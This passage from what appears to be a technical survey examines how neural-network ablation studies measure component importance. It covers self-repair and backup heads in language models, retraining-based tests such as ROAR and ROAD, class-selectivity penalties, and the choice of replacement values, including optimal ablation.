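Amjad and colleagues chose cumulative ablation partly because, as they note, removing many units together often does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Zhou and colleagues built a group of units for each class, at each step adding the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. On average, removing five units cut accuracy on the class by about 28%, and removing ten cut it by more than 40%. Removing random units made almost no difference.

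### How dropout changes the result

Dropout switches off random units during training, which encourages a network to spread information over several units. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that copying information across units could make a network robust to dropout, but that more copies than the dropout rate required would bring no further benefit. They trained digit classifiers with 10%, 20% or 30% of units dropped, on either true or random labels. All the networks lost little training accuracy while the share of ablated units stayed below the dropout rate. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels.

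Zhou and colleagues added 50% dropout to the last convolutional layer of their place classifier. With dropout, ablating any unit in that layer did much less damage to the class it affected most, but overall accuracy was also 2% lower. Units in the preceding layer became more important to individual classes.

So in an ordinary network, a low damage score may mean that a unit does little, while in a network trained with dropout, the unit may do a great deal that other units also do.

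### Direct and total effects

In the example with two copies, ablating one unit leaves the other's output unchanged. In language models, however, when a researcher ablates a component, later components often change their outputs and make up for part of the loss. This is called self-repair, and measuring it requires distinguishing between two effects.

Ordinary ablation measures the **total effect**, which is the change in the model's output when all later components recompute their outputs in response. The **direct effect** is the change when every later component keeps its original output, so only the ablated component's own contribution to the final sum is missing.

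Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, so removing it has a direct effect of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have restored the other 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, even though removing a component can also remove information that later components use. They studied a seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays, and ablated each layer's attention output or MLP output in turn, replacing it with values from other prompts.

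Removing an attention layer made a later attention layer, usually just one, contribute more to the model's original answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship between the direct effect and the compensation was also close to linear there, with a straight line explaining 92% of the variance at layer 23 of 32.

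Researchers had suspected that dropout caused self-repair. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, so there must be at least one other cause.

### What causes self-repair

Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary text instead of factual prompts. In their main experiment, they ablated each head of Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens from its training data. Many heads showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the self-repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

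Some of the repair came from rescaling, which involves no learned backup. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which makes everything that remains larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the division leaves everything else 2% larger. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. Zero ablation can shrink the stream especially strongly.

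Another part came from components that oppose earlier ones. Suppose one component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response. The direct effect of removing the first is −x. But the later component then no longer subtracts 0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x in total. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and they traced much of it to small numbers of MLP units, which differed from prompt to prompt.

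In this last case, ablation probably doesn't understate the first component's contribution. That component improves the intact model by only 0.3x, because the second component cancels the rest. If the second component were instead a backup that took over only when the first failed, the intact model would get the full x from the first component, and ablation would hide that contribution.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) suggests that much self-repair is of the opposing kind. Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two units accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the answer. They moved these units' outputs in steps from the value for a true statement to the value for a matching false one, or the reverse, rather than deleting the units. Most of the later components responded in proportion from the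 start, whereas a backup that switched on after a failure would have done nothing at first and then jumped.

Of 81 later components, 68 reliably followed a sloping straight line, with 52 opposing the main units and 16 reinforcing them. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. They conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, the release of opposition that was already present. This is a broad claim to base mainly on one true-or-false task and on components chosen because their outputs related to truth or falsehood, although seven heads in a second task behaved the same way.

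*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just added, even without ablation. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and when the researchers removed the output, the next layer often pushed in the direction of what was missing.

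They did not find this pattern in the GPT-2 or Phi families and tentatively link its absence to dropout. But self-repair is best documented in GPT-2, so correction between neighbouring layers cannot fully explain it.

### Ablating groups and measuring direct effects

That case concerns sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads known as name movers do much of the copying of the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing all three heads reduced the margin between the two names' logits only from 2.57 to 2.29, which makes the heads look almost irrelevant.

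Eight backup heads compensated for much of the loss. Their combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers were removed. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs, which reduced the margin by a further 0.57. This confirms that the backups compensated by changing their outputs.

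Ablation can understate a component's importance, but defenders of the method can reply that researchers can address this by removing components in groups or measuring their direct effects. Both approaches work on the trained network as it stands.

Measuring direct effects reveals the name movers immediately, because freezing later components prevents any repair. Direct effects complement ordinary ablation but can't replace it, because they capture only what a component itself adds to the final total. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect, because their outputs matter only through how later layers use them. Direct effects can also overstate a contribution. When a component adds x and a later one cancels 0.7x, the direct effect is still the full x.

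Ablating groups has no such blind spot, but a researcher has to know which groups to try. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless component on any score computed for one component at a time in the intact model. They instead remove a known set first, then test how much more damage removing each remaining component does than it did in the intact model. The number of runs grows with the number of components, not the number of possible groups.

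On the name-copying task, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Its rankings were much less precise in 12 further tests covering four kinds of mechanism. They agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of those tests, but the average correlation was only 0.123. The method also needs a researcher to supply the first set of components.

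Removing more components can also lead to more repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text from Pythia-410M, one at a time. As more were removed, the backup response grew, and heads that had been suppressing the answer almost stopped doing so. Ablating a group that looks complete may therefore still not reveal the full loss.

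Rushing and Nanda add that ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce, where its behaviour is hard to interpret. They recommend either holding the final rescaling fixed or avoiding zero ablation. Gong and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, which made the backups easier to identify and raised the 94% figure to 98%.

Ablating a perfectly chosen group still doesn't show how much each unit contributes. In the example with two copies of a signal, removing both units shows that the pair is worth 1. No ablation shows each unit's share, because a unit is worth ¼ while the other is present and ¾ once the other is gone.

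## The case for training without the unit

Even when researchers ablate units in larger groups, the network has learned its weights with those units in place. Leavitt and Morcos argue that ablation therefore cannot show whether networks need what the units do. They suggest that reliance on ablation also explains why findings on selective units conflict. Morcos and colleagues found that class-selective units mattered less than others in image classifiers, while one study of language networks found that selective units mattered more.

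Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they silence part of an animal's brain. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, compared sudden silencing with permanent lesions of the same areas in rats and songbirds. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* summarizes this and related work as showing that sudden silencing can cause severe deficits, while animals with permanent lesions are unaffected or recover within days. In the songbirds, silencing one area disturbed activity in a downstream area, and song recovered once that area had adjusted. The Neurocritic's *this week in neuroblunders optogenetics* (2015) points out that a few of the earliest songs after the lesions were badly degraded. The closest parallel in a neural network is fine-tuning after removal, because the birds had learned to sing with the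 area intact.

### Penalizing selectivity during training

Single units have no identity before training, so Leavitt and Morcos trained a property, class selectivity, out of all the hidden units at once. They measured it with the index (a − b)/(a + b) that Morcos and colleagues had used, adding a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a unit never responds. A unit that averages 3 on cats (a) and 1 on everything else (b) has a selectivity of 0.5.

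This index changes smoothly as the weights change, so gradient descent can lower it in the same way that it lowers the loss. Leavitt and Morcos added it to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

They averaged selectivity within each layer and then across layers, so that layers with many units would not dominate. They left out the output layer because its units have to be selective for the network to classify anything.

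The scale α sets how strongly the loss rewards selectivity (α > 0) or penalizes it (α < 0). At α = 0 training is ordinary. At α = −1 a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, so training reduces selectivity as long as the classification loss does not rise by more than the penalty falls.

For each value of α, they trained 20 networks from different random initial weights, or five for ResNet50, their largest architecture. They used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

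| Network and images | Reduction in mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | Rises from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 times | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times | Falls by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times | Falls by 0.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times | Falls by about 1% |

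ResNet50 also gained more than 1% on Tiny ImageNet. In ResNet18, accuracy fell below its original level only after mean selectivity had dropped from 0.35 to about 0.10.

Training networks without most of their selectivity lowered test accuracy only slightly, and moderately reducing selectivity raised it in two networks. These gains are consistent with the proof that retraining cannot beat the best intact network, because that proof concerns training loss.

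An extra penalty can improve test accuracy simply by making it harder for a network to fit noise in its training data. Leavitt and Morcos also reversed the sign of α to reward selectivity. This lowered ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest value they tried, and at α = 5 accuracy was only about 25%. The improvement therefore depends on penalizing selectivity rather than rewarding it, although the penalty might still help partly by limiting overfitting.

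### Checking that the selectivity had gone

A network could satisfy the penalty while keeping its selectivity, by spreading that selectivity over several units. Suppose one unit outputs c, which is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and another outputs d, which is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats. Both have a selectivity of 1. If training replaces them with units that output 2c + d and c + 2d, each unit responds to both animals, and its selectivity is only 1/3. But the next layer can recover c exactly by doubling the first output, subtracting the second and dividing by 3, so the network could work as before despite the lower index.

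Leavitt and Morcos tested for this with canonical correlation analysis, which compares two networks by finding the weighted sums of one network's units that best match weighted sums of the other's. Mixing units together, as in the cat and dog example, doesn't change the result. If the penalty had only caused mixing, the penalized networks should have been as similar to ordinary networks as they were to each other. Instead, they were less similar to ordinary networks than to each other at every penalty strength except the weakest one for ResNet18, which means the penalty had also changed what the units represented.

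They also searched each layer for the weighted sum of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in mixtures of units as well as in single units. But the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, which lie just before the output, where the network has to separate the classes. Much of the selectivity in those layers may have remained in mixtures of units.

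### What selectivity does early in training

If networks do well without so much selectivity, it is unclear why they learn it. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, looked for an answer in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). They followed ResNet-50 through 90 epochs, or passes through the training data, on ImageNet.

Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the early and intermediate layers and settled at a lower level, but it stayed high in the last group of layers.

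At different points in training, they zeroed units in order of selectivity, starting with the most selective. In two of the three early and intermediate groups of layers, this clearly did more damage in the first few epochs than later on. Removing units in random order did about as much damage early in training as late. Even early on, random removal did more damage than selective removal, so the selective units became less important over time but were never the most important.

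Ranadive and colleagues then penalized selectivity in these layers at α = −20, a strength that had badly damaged the networks in the earlier study. Networks penalized from the start ended up significantly less accurate than ordinary ones, but those penalized from epoch 5 onward were almost as accurate as ordinary ones. Starting the penalty at any point from epoch 1 gave similar results. The harm therefore came from suppressing selectivity during the first epoch. When the researchers lifted the penalty after a few epochs, the networks took more than 20 further epochs to recover.

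One possible reason is that a network behaves almost like a linear one at the start of training. Ranadive and colleagues found that early and late layers represented images in similar ways during this phase. They speculate that late layers use the selective units in early layers as a crude shortcut, which the network later stops relying on. They did not test whether the rest of training succeeds because of this shortcut.

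These experiments complicate the case for retraining. The networks penalized from epoch 5 show that ResNet-50 can be accurate with low selectivity, but training with the penalty from the start did not produce such a network. A researcher who had only penalized networks from the start might have concluded that a trained network needs selective units, when it needed them only to learn. Similarly, a single unit may help a network learn and then become dispensable, in which case retraining without it could reduce accuracy more than ablating it after training.

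### Removing pixels and retraining

Researchers have applied the same reasoning to a network's inputs. An attribution method scores each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to the network's answer. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the answer would change if the pixel changed slightly. To test such a method, researchers often delete the highest-scoring pixels and measure how much accuracy falls. But an image full of blank pixels is unlike anything the network saw in training, so accuracy may fall even if the deleted pixels held no useful information.

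Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed remove and retrain, or ROAR, to separate these two causes. (Sara Hooker is not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) The test has four steps:

1. Train a network and use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
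3. Train new networks from random weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

An attribution method scores better the further accuracy falls. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three sets of photographs. They trained five ResNet-50 networks for each combination of method, dataset and share of pixels removed. For comparison, they removed random pixels in one test and, in another, pixels along edges found by a standard filter that does not use the network.

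Most of the damage from removing random pixels came from the network's unfamiliarity with the altered images. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with an average value cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%, recovering 63 of the 76 points lost. Using an average instead of zero was therefore not enough to protect the original network.

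Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial example with 16 input features, only four of which contained information about the label. All 16 contained the same source of noise in different amounts. They tested the worst possible ranking, which rated the 12 uninformative features as most important, so those were deleted first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

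The reason is much the same as for the unit that always outputs 5. The original model could subtract the uninformative features from the informative ones to cancel the shared noise, so deleting the uninformative features brought the noise back. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features.

On real photographs, removing the pixels chosen by popular attribution methods (gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) harmed retrained networks no more than removing random pixels, and often less. Without retraining, the same methods had seemed to work. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better than chance after retraining. Both score many noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes their variance.

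Statisticians have made a similar argument about simpler models. Shuffling one variable among the examples produces combinations that never occur, such as an adult's height with a baby's weight, so the model has to extrapolate. According to *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), measuring a variable's importance properly requires training at least one more model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, agree that shuffling causes this problem but propose other remedies, including one that accounts for the other variables when replacing a value.

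### What retrained networks learn from altered images

Retraining adapts a network to blank pixels, but it also lets the network learn from their positions. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, and deleting the marked pixels leaves a blank patch in the same place. A retrained network can use the patch's position to give the right answer, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good method gets a bad score.

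To measure this leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, which mark the pixels a method would delete but contain none of the image's colours. On CIFAR-10, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for the full images. Removing a unit from a network avoids this problem because the same unit is missing for every image, so its absence can't help the network classify them.

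Rong and colleagues made the deletions harder to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They ranked eight attribution methods with and without retraining. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.15 when the replacement was a fixed colour and 0.84 with the blended pixels. When they deleted the least important pixels first, switching from the fixed colour to blended pixels raised the correlation from 0.09 to 0.94. They concluded that a good replacement value makes retraining unnecessary, and skipping it cuts computing time by about 99%.

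Their test, remove and debias (ROAD), shares another weakness with ROAR. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring a map of pixel scores usually improves its result, even though blurring uses only the map and so cannot add information about the network. In both tests, lower accuracy counts as a better score, and blurring lowered accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD.

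The shape of the deleted regions seems to explain this. Song and colleagues deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs, without using any attribution method. Retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28.2% when they formed a single rectangle. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can fill in scattered gaps far more easily than a large hole. Blurring a map makes its high-scoring pixels cluster together. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to delete whole objects, so part of these methods' advantage may have come from the shape of the holes.

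The simpler methods' poor results may also be partly due to how ROAR orders the pixels. Some pixels get strongly negative scores because they count as evidence for a different class. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, so these pixels remain, and a retrained network can learn from them. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. In one example using Integrated Gradients, retrained accuracy with 90% of the pixels deleted was 6% lower than after random deletion. Hooker and colleagues had seen a smaller effect of the same kind when they squared the scores, which also discards the sign. The simpler methods then did slightly better than random deletion.

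### A different network

The main objection to all these experiments is that the retrained network may work differently from the original. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on attribution methods, argues for this reason that ROAR shows which features matter in a dataset more than which ones a particular model uses.

Suppose two pixels always have the same value and either one is enough to predict the label. A network that uses only the left pixel fails when that pixel is deleted, but a network retrained without it learns to use the right pixel and is just as accurate. An attribution method that correctly identified the left pixel would therefore get the worst possible score. Cai and colleagues call what the retrained network uses "residual information", and note that standard training does not make a network use every informative feature.

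The objection also applies to class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos accept that penalized networks may learn different solutions, and their finding that penalized and ordinary networks represent images differently supports this. An ordinary ResNet18 might still depend on its selective units, and only an experiment on that network can show whether it does.

Leavitt and Morcos answer that they were asking about a task and an architecture, not about one trained network. One accurate image classifier without highly selective units, however it works, is enough to refute the claim that image classifiers need them. The evidence that selectivity does harm is weaker, because reducing it improved some networks but not others. Leavitt and Morcos also warn that their results come only from image classifiers, and developers would have to train away parts of language models to find out whether the same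 is true of language models.

Hooker and colleagues instead use retraining to draw a conclusion about the original network. If accuracy falls even after retraining, they argue, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original model. This reasoning is sound provided that retraining finds a good solution, because if no network of that design can do well without certain pixels, the original must have used them to do well. By the same reasoning, if training without a unit lowers accuracy, ablating that unit in the original network must lower it at least as much.

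A small drop in performance after retraining doesn't support such a conclusion, because the original network may have relied heavily on the unit or ignored it, and retraining gives the same result either way. Hooker and colleagues suggest deleting increasing numbers of pixels, so that a sudden fall in accuracy reveals when the last of several redundant features has gone. This shows that the features were redundant, but not which of them the original network used.

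Cai and colleagues try to get the benefits of retraining while staying closer to the original network. They keep the highest-scoring pixels instead of deleting them, then fine-tune only the final layer on the altered images. The earlier layers stay frozen, so the network can't learn new features from pixels it had ignored. Using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time makes this about 100 times faster than retraining from scratch. But the frozen layers still process images unlike any they were trained on, so the score may still include some of the damage that retraining was meant to remove.

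## The case for choosing a better replacement value

Part of the damage from ablation comes from the value that replaces a unit's output, and researchers can change that value without retraining. If a unit always outputs 5, replacing its output with 0 throws off the next layer's sums, while replacing it with 5 does no harm. Supporters of this middle position between ablation and retraining keep the trained network as it is, but they don't count harm from a badly chosen replacement value as a sign that the unit matters.

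### Five ways to fill the gap

Let A(x) be a component's output on an input x, and let M(x, a) be the network's output on x when a researcher replaces A(x) with a. Later components recompute their outputs, and the weights stay fixed. The main kinds of ablation differ only in the choice of a.

| Ablation | Network's output | Replacement value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | M(x, 0) | Zero |
| Mean | M(x, Ā) | Ā, the average of A over many inputs |
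| Resample | M(x, A(x′)) | The component's output on x′, another input drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | M(x, A(π(x))) | The component's output on π(x), a copy of x with the relevant detail changed |
| Optimal | M(x, a*) | a*, the constant that gives the lowest average loss |

For an attention head or a layer, A(x) is a list of numbers, so the replacement value is a list too.

Zero ablation is the simplest of these and remains common. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used it on two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. They zeroed about five to ten attention heads at a time. When they zeroed heads from a circuit for trivia questions, the smaller model's score fell to 0 on all four mathematics and science tests. In the larger model, zeroing the heads from its trivia circuit raised two of the four scores, by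 10.0 and 6.7 points, and slightly lowered the other two. The smaller model may have needed the information in those heads, or its later layers may have failed because zeroing removed a large constant from their input. Repeating the test with a second replacement value would help distinguish these explanations.

Counterfactual ablation is standard in work on circuits. For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", π(x) is the same sentence with different names. A head that tracks grammar gives much the same output on both versions, so the swap preserves its function and changes only what depends on the names. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which grades methods for finding circuits, replaces components in this way. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses a gradual version, αA(x) + (1 − α)A(π(x)), where α runs from 1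 (component intact) to 0 (component fully replaced). Because α can take values in between, gradient descent can learn which components a task needs.

Li and Janson see two drawbacks in counterfactual ablation. Someone has to design the matched inputs for every new task, which may be impossible for broad behaviours. The replacement value may still carry information about x.

### The argument for resampling

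Causal scrubbing is a method for testing explanations of a network's behaviour. If an explanation treats some activations as irrelevant, the researcher replaces them with activations from randomly chosen inputs and checks whether the network still performs as well. Its developers chose this resampling because they had three objections to using zeros or means as replacements.

They object first that a component may never produce either value. If its two outputs always fall on a ring, for example, their mean lies in the empty middle. Later layers were not trained on such values, so the network could do better or worse than it should.

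Mean ablation can also have an arbitrary effect on measured performance. Suppose a module is irrelevant to some examples, but the network gives larger outputs when the module is set to its mean, a value it never took during training. If the network's outputs on those examples are usually too high, mean ablation makes them worse and the module looks useful. If they are usually too low, mean ablation improves them and the module looks harmful. Resampling avoids both mistakes because it inserts only values that the module produces.

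Their last objection to using a constant is that it removes variation the network may rely on. They imagine a network with three modules, trained with dropout. It normally uses M1 and M2, but when dropout switches off M2, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. Suppose M2's mean output is zero. Zero ablation and mean ablation then affect the rest of the network the same way dropout does. The network switches to M3, performance barely changes, and a researcher who guessed that M2 was irrelevant seems to be right. If the researcher resamples M2 instead, the network keeps using M2's output, which now comes from a different input, and performance drops sharply.

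The developers admit that this example is somewhat unrealistic, though the backup heads in GPT-2 Small resemble M3. Resampling correctly refutes the claim that the network's answers do not depend on M2, but it does not show that the network needs M2. Zeroing M2 shows that the network hardly needs it. Causal scrubbing tests claims that a network's answers do not depend on a given part, so resampling suits it.

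Resampling is also less effective than the first objection suggests at keeping activations similar to those the network normally produces. The other units in a layer nearly determine each unit's value, so even if a resampled value is common on its own, it will almost never occur together with the other units' values on the current input.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson ask how well this particular network could have done on a task without the component, and they derive three requirements from that question. Everything else in the network must stay fixed, because the question is about this network. The replacement value must carry no information about the current input, or the component would not be gone. It must also be the value that leaves the network performing best among those that meet this condition. If two values both remove all the component's information and one does more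 harm, the missing information cannot explain the extra harm.

They divide the damage into deletion, the harm from losing what the component conveyed about the input, and spoofing, the harm from false information in the replacement value. With spoofing, the network may treat the input as a different one, or it may behave unpredictably because it receives a contradictory mixture of signals that never occurred in training.

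Their example of the first kind is a classifier that receives only two inputs, x and x′, and uses a single component to distinguish them. It gives class 1 a probability of 1 on x, and class 2 a probability of 1 on x′. Without the component's information, the sensible output is 0.5 for each class, which has a loss of 0.69. If a researcher inserts A(x′), the component's value on x′, while the network processes x, the network gives the wrong class a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. Spoofing can therefore occur even when the inserted value is one the component normally produces.

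In the three-module example, zeroing M2 causes only deletion, which M3 largely makes up for. Resampling M2 causes a large drop because of spoofing. Causal scrubbing is meant to detect that drop, while Li and Janson want to exclude it.

Training a network with dropout would also avoid spoofing, because later layers would learn to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing. Li and Janson reject this for interpretability because it produces a different network, which spreads its computation over more components and is therefore harder to analyse.

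### Optimal ablation

Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average over x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

L is the loss, measured here between the ablated network's output and the intact network's output, M(x).

No replacement that is independent of the input x can do less damage than the constant a*, by the earlier proof about averages. Li and Janson conclude that any extra damage from such a replacement is entirely spoofing, because a* gives the network no more information about x than the replacement does.

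There is no general formula for a*. Li and Janson start from the mean and use gradient descent to adjust the constant while all the network's weights stay frozen.

The proof does not cover the method, used by some researchers, of adding random noise to a component's output instead of replacing it, which leaves some of the original information in place. Li and Janson compared the two approaches on GPT-2 XL, using prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The intact model gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise to the words that name the subject reduced this to 12.3%, and replacing them with a trained constant reduced it to 8.7%. The constant did more damage because it removed the subject completely.

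They then restored the original outputs of a few layers at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. When the replacement was the constant, restoring five attention layers (30 to 34) recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. When it was noise, no set of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. Sets centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant thus gave a clearer separation between layers that seemed to matter and layers that did not.

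### How much of the damage is spoofing?

Li and Janson compared the methods on the name-copying task in GPT-2 Small. They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in turn.

| Ablation | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share of this method's, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
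| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By their reasoning, spoofing caused nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing the median component, and two-thirds even when the replacement value was the mean. Zeroing also changed the order of the components, giving the ranking that agreed least with the one from counterfactual ablation. For the median component, counterfactual ablation did only slightly more damage than optimal ablation, but on average it did more than eight times as much, so the difference must have been much larger for some components.

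These figures measure how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's, not from the correct names. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Li and Janson chose this loss partly because the intact model gives a probability for every possible next word, while a real text shows only one. This loss also prevents an ablated model from scoring better than the intact one. They accept that the two kinds of loss can lead to very different conclusions. The 11.1% is therefore not a ratio of ablation damage as defined earlier, and it can't be compared directly with the performance a network loses when it is retrained without the same parts.

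The extra damage may also not all be spoofing. Every prompt in this task calls for a name. If a head only signals that a name should come next, its output is roughly the same on every prompt, and a constant can reproduce it. Optimal ablation would then cause almost no damage, although the model could not do the task without that signal. Zero ablation would remove the signal and cause the damage. "Information about the input" here means information that distinguishes one prompt in the test set from another, so both a* and the mean can preserve whatever the prompts have in common. A wider range of prompts would reduce this problem.

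### Replacing everything outside a circuit

The replacement value matters more when a researcher tests a circuit by ablating the rest of the model, because spoofing can then come from hundreds of components at once. Li and Janson described GPT-2 Small as a network of 32,491 connections between components and searched for small sets of connections that could carry out the name-copying task. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% less than under mean ablation, and 88% less than under resampling. The advantage was larger for smaller circuits.

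Li and Janson also tested the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand for this task. With the other replacement methods, automatic searches found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the hand-built one. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Li and Janson argue that the hand-built circuit contains most of what matters, and that spoofing by the excluded components had made it look bad.

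Another explanation is that the trained constants help the circuit do things it does not normally do. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms the model had not been using for the task, but they consider this unlikely for complex tasks because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. GPT-2 Small weakens this argument because its backup heads are dormant mechanisms for this very task.

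### No standard value is always the gentlest

Optimal ablation does the least damage by construction, but finding a* takes training for each component or circuit. Neither zero, the mean nor a resampled value is a reliable substitute, because the best of the three varies from one network to another.

In the linear two-unit example, the mean was the best constant, but when the next layer has a threshold, the mean can be worse than 0. Suppose a unit outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest, so its mean is 1, and a unit in the next layer switches on when it receives more than 0.5. Replacing the first unit's output with 0 keeps the next unit off, which is wrong on 10% of inputs. Replacing it with the mean keeps the next unit on, which is wrong on 90%. With resampling, the next unit is wrong whenever the drawn value differs from the true one, which happens on 18% of inputs.

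Something similar may explain why Morcos and colleagues found means more harmful than zeros in their CIFAR-10 networks. Rectifier units often output exactly zero, and a unit that is usually silent may rarely output its mean value. Morcos and colleagues note that a replacement value can do drastic damage if the unit is very unlikely to produce it. Zeros do far more harm than means when they replace massive activations. These are a handful of values inside a language model that are thousands of times larger than the rest.

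In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama proposed using each unit's most common value instead. They sorted a unit's outputs into narrow bins and used the midpoint of the fullest bin, on the theory that a unit outputs this value when the input contains nothing relevant to it. They then replaced randomly chosen units inside the attention heads of four models. The table gives accuracy with half of the units in these heads replaced.

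| Replacement value | OPT 1.3B (text) | Mistral 7B (text) | RoBERTa (text) | ViT (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resampled (best version) | 29.9% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 39.3% |

The most common value did best in the three text models, and the first three methods were about equal in the image model. Resampling did much worse, but Pochinkov and colleagues used a slightly unusual version of it. They took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens, machine-written text or random pixels rather than from real examples, which probably made the values more disruptive.

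With 90% of the units replaced, the order changed. In RoBERTa, values from random tokens gave the lowest loss (11.3), followed by zeros (13.0), means (13.3) and the most common values (13.5). The least damaging method can therefore depend on both the network and how much of it is replaced.

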